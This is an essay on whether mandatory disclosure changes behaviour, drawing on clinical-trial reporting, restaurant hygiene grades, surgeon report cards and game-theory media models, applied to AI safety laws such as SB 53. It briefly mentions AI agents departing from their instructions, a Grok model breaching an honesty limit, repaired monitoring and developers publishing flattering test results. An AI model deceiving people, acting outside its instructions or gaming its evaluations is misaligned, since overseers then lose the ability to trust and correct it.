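A 2007 American law requires many organisations that run clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of taking the last measurement of the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a federal rule settled the question in 2017.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the 4,209 trials, and for 63.8% when late reports were included. The on-time share had stopped rising more than a year earlier. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials run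 by US government bodies had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

The law allows fines of up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a trial that is a year late, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, has rarely gone beyond warnings. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The enforcement table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page shows no fines against the eight recipients. When campaigners petitioned the agency to impose fines, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to go further, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

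In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). DeVito and colleagues think lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance.

The law seems to have worked much better for trials that companies used to win drug approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neurological and psychiatric drugs that fell under the law with earlier trials that did not. Companies had posted results for all 41 of the trials under the law and for 10 of the 101 earlier ones.

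They also became more open about disappointing results. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 went unpublished and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six of the later ones were published, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to prove much, and reporting might have improved without the law. But a company that wants a drug approved has an obvious reason to keep the regulator happy, which most sponsors in the larger study may not have had.

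A fine for an AI developer may achieve little unless officials impose it or have something else the developer wants. California's $1 million penalty could prove as ineffective as the FDA's. The main difference is that thousands of organisations run trials, while only a handful develop frontier models, so a missing system card, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is much easier to notice than missing trial results. A missing test is harder to spot because AI developers, unlike trial sponsors, don't have to register their tests in advance.

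These studies also cover only the first step, publication. They show whether sponsors posted their results, but not whether doctors then prescribed different drugs.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading once seemed to show that compulsory disclosure could improve conduct, influence customers and reduce harm. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display to customers. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%.

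Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified about whether to adopt grading.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after restaurant grading began. They used other digestive illnesses as a check, because cleaner restaurants shouldn't prevent ulcers. If hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 25% in Los Angeles and 5% elsewhere, while admissions for ulcers stayed level in both, the method would attribute a fall of about 20 percentage points to grading. This works only if Los Angeles and the rest of the state would have followed the same trend without grading.

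Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the trends differed. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California in the years before grading, so illness there was already falling. When the researchers applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. The effect also disappeared when they corrected the assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

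Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They still found a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. The southern California comparison matters most because those counties had the same outbreak.

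The new analysis doesn't prove that grading fails. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explained that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so even better-designed studies could miss a substantial effect. They also did not challenge the findings on inspection scores and customers.

*Digitizing Disclosure* supports those findings. It reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. Better scores don't always mean cleaner kitchens, though. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

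A law can improve a published score without anyone being able to show that it reduced harm. This problem will be worse for AI, because catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning and nobody will be able to tell from hospital statistics whether SB 53 prevented one. A diner who sees a bad grade can avoid the risk by eating elsewhere, but someone whom a model-assisted attack would injure is often not a customer, so they can't protect themselves by switching to another product.

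### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. Ho and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the report cards made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

For example, a hypothetical surgeon has 80 ordinary patients, each with a 1% risk of dying after the operation, and 20 very sick ones, each with a 15% risk. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If she turns the sick patients away, her published rate falls to 1%. But if 30% of them die without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises to 6.8. Officials can adjust the published rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon may see warning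 signs that the records don't capture.

An AI developer can also be selective, by choosing easier tests or publishing results only for the safest version of its model. Its reports will then improve while the danger stays the same. But outsiders can retest a released model and may expose a flattering choice, whereas nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient.

### Models of media pressure

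Customers who read the news may be able to punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere, even if victims can't. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* explores this idea with game theory. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of media. Accurate media investigate developers and are right most of the time, but users pay for the information. Free media don't investigate, so their advice is no better than chance. Over many rounds, developers and users tend to copy the strategies that have had the highest payoffs.

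A safe developer wins over a reader of accurate media with probability *q*, the accuracy of the reporting, and an unsafe one does so with probability 1 − *q*. All other users treat both developers alike. If *b* is the developer's gain from each adoption and *c* is the extra cost of safety, safe development pays only when the share of users who follow accurate media is above

*c* / ((2*q* − 1) × *b*).

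The table applies this formula with *b* = 0.4, the value the researchers use in their main examples.

| Accuracy of the media | Share of users needed if safety costs 0.1 | Share of users needed if safety costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 63% |
| 80% | 42% | 83% |
| 70% | 63% | Impossible |
| 60% | Impossible | Impossible |

In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for media reports that are right 90% of the time. Once about 88% of products are safe, users do better by trusting every product and not paying for reports. Developers can then profit from unsafe products until users start paying for reports again, so the model tends to go in cycles. If fewer than about 30% of products are safe, even users who pay for reports would do better by avoiding AI altogether.

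The outcome can therefore depend on where the industry starts. In two runs that differed only in their starting point, safe development kept recurring when half the developers began as safe, but died out when 45% did. Of the more than a million starting points the researchers tried, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting AI. Populations could recover from that state when players occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

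Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators and let the media decide whether to investigate. In this model, accurate reporting collapses if accuracy has little effect on journalists' reputations. When the media do report accurately on developers, regulators stop investing in their own checks because users are already avoiding unsafe products. This conflicts with the expectation that publication and strict regulation reinforce each other.

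In both models, the cost of investigation helps determine whether safe development spreads. Compulsory publication could lower that cost, since a reporter who can read a test result doesn't have to spend weeks finding a source. It could also make reporting more accurate if the published summaries are informative, though many so far have not been.

None of this is evidence about real companies. The researchers chose the payoffs, and nobody has measured what share of AI customers would switch because of a safety report. The simpler model counts only harm to the user, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation, and its creators say it doesn't capture harm to society at large. It may therefore describe an unreliable chatbot reasonably well, but it is of little use for studying the risk of a biological weapon.

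Balabanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. That experiment shows how two language models respond to a written game, which may have little to do with how a company's board decides. The researchers say there isn't yet clear data on the effects of different kinds of AI regulation.

### What AI companies have done so far

Bad publicity sometimes changes what technology companies do. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* gives three examples. Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one included advice to put glue on pizza. Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in after *The Guardian* revealed that contractors were listening to them. OpenAI removed clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after Vox exposed them. In all three cases the pressure came from users or journalists, not from a safety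 result the company had published.

xAI may come closer. Outsiders noticed when one of its models broke the honesty limit in its published framework, and a later Grok model scored just within the limit. The published limit and score may have led xAI to change its training, but the later score can't show whether they did.

OpenAI has recently made larger changes, but in response to the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, the company said it was adding stronger controls on its agents and testing them in more isolated environments, according to the Los Angeles Times. It has also created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI would have had strong reasons to do all this even if it had never published a report. Similarly, Anthropic quickly repaired its monitoring after METR's visit, which is evidence for outside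 access more than for publication.

Anthropic's thinner framework for SB 53 is evidence to the contrary, though it shows a change in what the company promises, not necessarily in how it tests its models.

These cases don't show that a duty to publish has changed a release, a test or a safeguard, but they don't rule it out. A manager who postpones a launch to avoid publishing a bad score has no reason to announce it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress ask AI companies under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Legislators could also ask whether a company has ever changed a model because it would have to publish a result. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also reveal internal records, if it gets that far.

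### More trust and better-placed trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave reasons to doubt that openness increases trust, as supporters of publication often hope it will for AI companies. She argued that openness removes secrecy but doesn't necessarily stop deception, which does more damage to trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less honestly, and readers may receive more information than they can sort or check. In her view, people need evidence that helps them judge whom to trust, and for what.

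More trust is therefore the wrong goal if some companies don't deserve it. Suppose half the public trusts the safety claims of a careful developer, and half trusts those of a careless one. Publication could have any of these effects:

| | Trust the careful developer | Trust the careless developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Long reports impress everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
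| Bad news damages the whole industry | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Readers can tell the two apart | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Average trust rises most when long reports impress everyone, but readers are then no better at telling which developer deserves trust. When they can tell, more people trust the deserving developer and fewer trust the other, but average trust falls by ten points, so a company that measured only the average would consider the result a failure.

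Polls on AI policy don't show whether compulsory publication changes conduct or trust. Wiblin writes that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He doesn't name the pollster or give the exact questions or sample size, so the figures deserve some caution. They also concern rules and speed, not publication or trust. A person could want strict rules because she doesn't believe anything the companies publish about themselves.

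Pollsters would learn more by asking about particular claims that experts can check, such as "If this company said its new model could not help someone make a biological weapon, would you believe it?" A broad question like "Do you trust AI companies?" tends to draw out a general mood. Pollsters would also have to ask about several companies separately, since an average can't show whether people trust the companies that deserve it.

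### A study of the state laws

The state laws could provide better evidence about conduct if researchers could see what happens between a test and a release. For each frontier model, they would need the date and result of every important safety test, any later change to the safeguards, and the launch date. Companies would probably share this only in confidence. The main measure would be how often a company strengthened a safeguard or delayed a launch after a worrying result. Researchers should also count the tests, to check the objection that a duty to publish discourages testing.

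Comparing released models with internal ones at the same company would help show whether publication changes conduct, because the public sees summaries of risk assessments only for released models, while assessments of internal use stay confidential. If companies began to fix problems faster in released models but not in models they used internally, publicity would be a plausible cause, but so would the need to satisfy customers. Comparing 2025 with 2027 wouldn't be enough, because the Hugging Face attack would probably have changed companies' behaviour even without a law.

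The small number of developers makes it seriously difficult to measure whether compulsory publication changes conduct. Suppose eight companies release five models each per year, and the share of releases with a strengthened safeguard rises from 30% to 50%. With one year of data before the law and one after, the 95% margin of error on that 20-point rise would be about 21 points, so the rise could be due to chance. With two years on each side, the margin would fall to about 15 points. Even that is optimistic, because releases from the same company aren't independent evidence.

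Officials could get some evidence sooner by running an experiment. New York's office could put a random half of the published summaries on a prominent page that compares models, much as Yelp displayed hygiene alerts, and leave the rest on the companies' own websites. If companies featured on the page improved their safeguards more before their next release, that would suggest that visibility affects conduct. The experiment would not show the effect of requiring publication, because every company would still have to publish.

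Trust is easier to study, because researchers can recruit as many readers as they need. They could choose two developers whose safety claims a government institute has since tested, one that did well and one that did badly. A random half of 2,000 people would read both companies' published summaries, and then everyone would say how far they believed each company's claims. If the readers trusted both companies more than the non-readers did, and by the same amount, publication would have failed O'Neill's test. If they trusted the better company more and the worse one less, the summaries would have helped people place their trust well, whatever happened to average trust.
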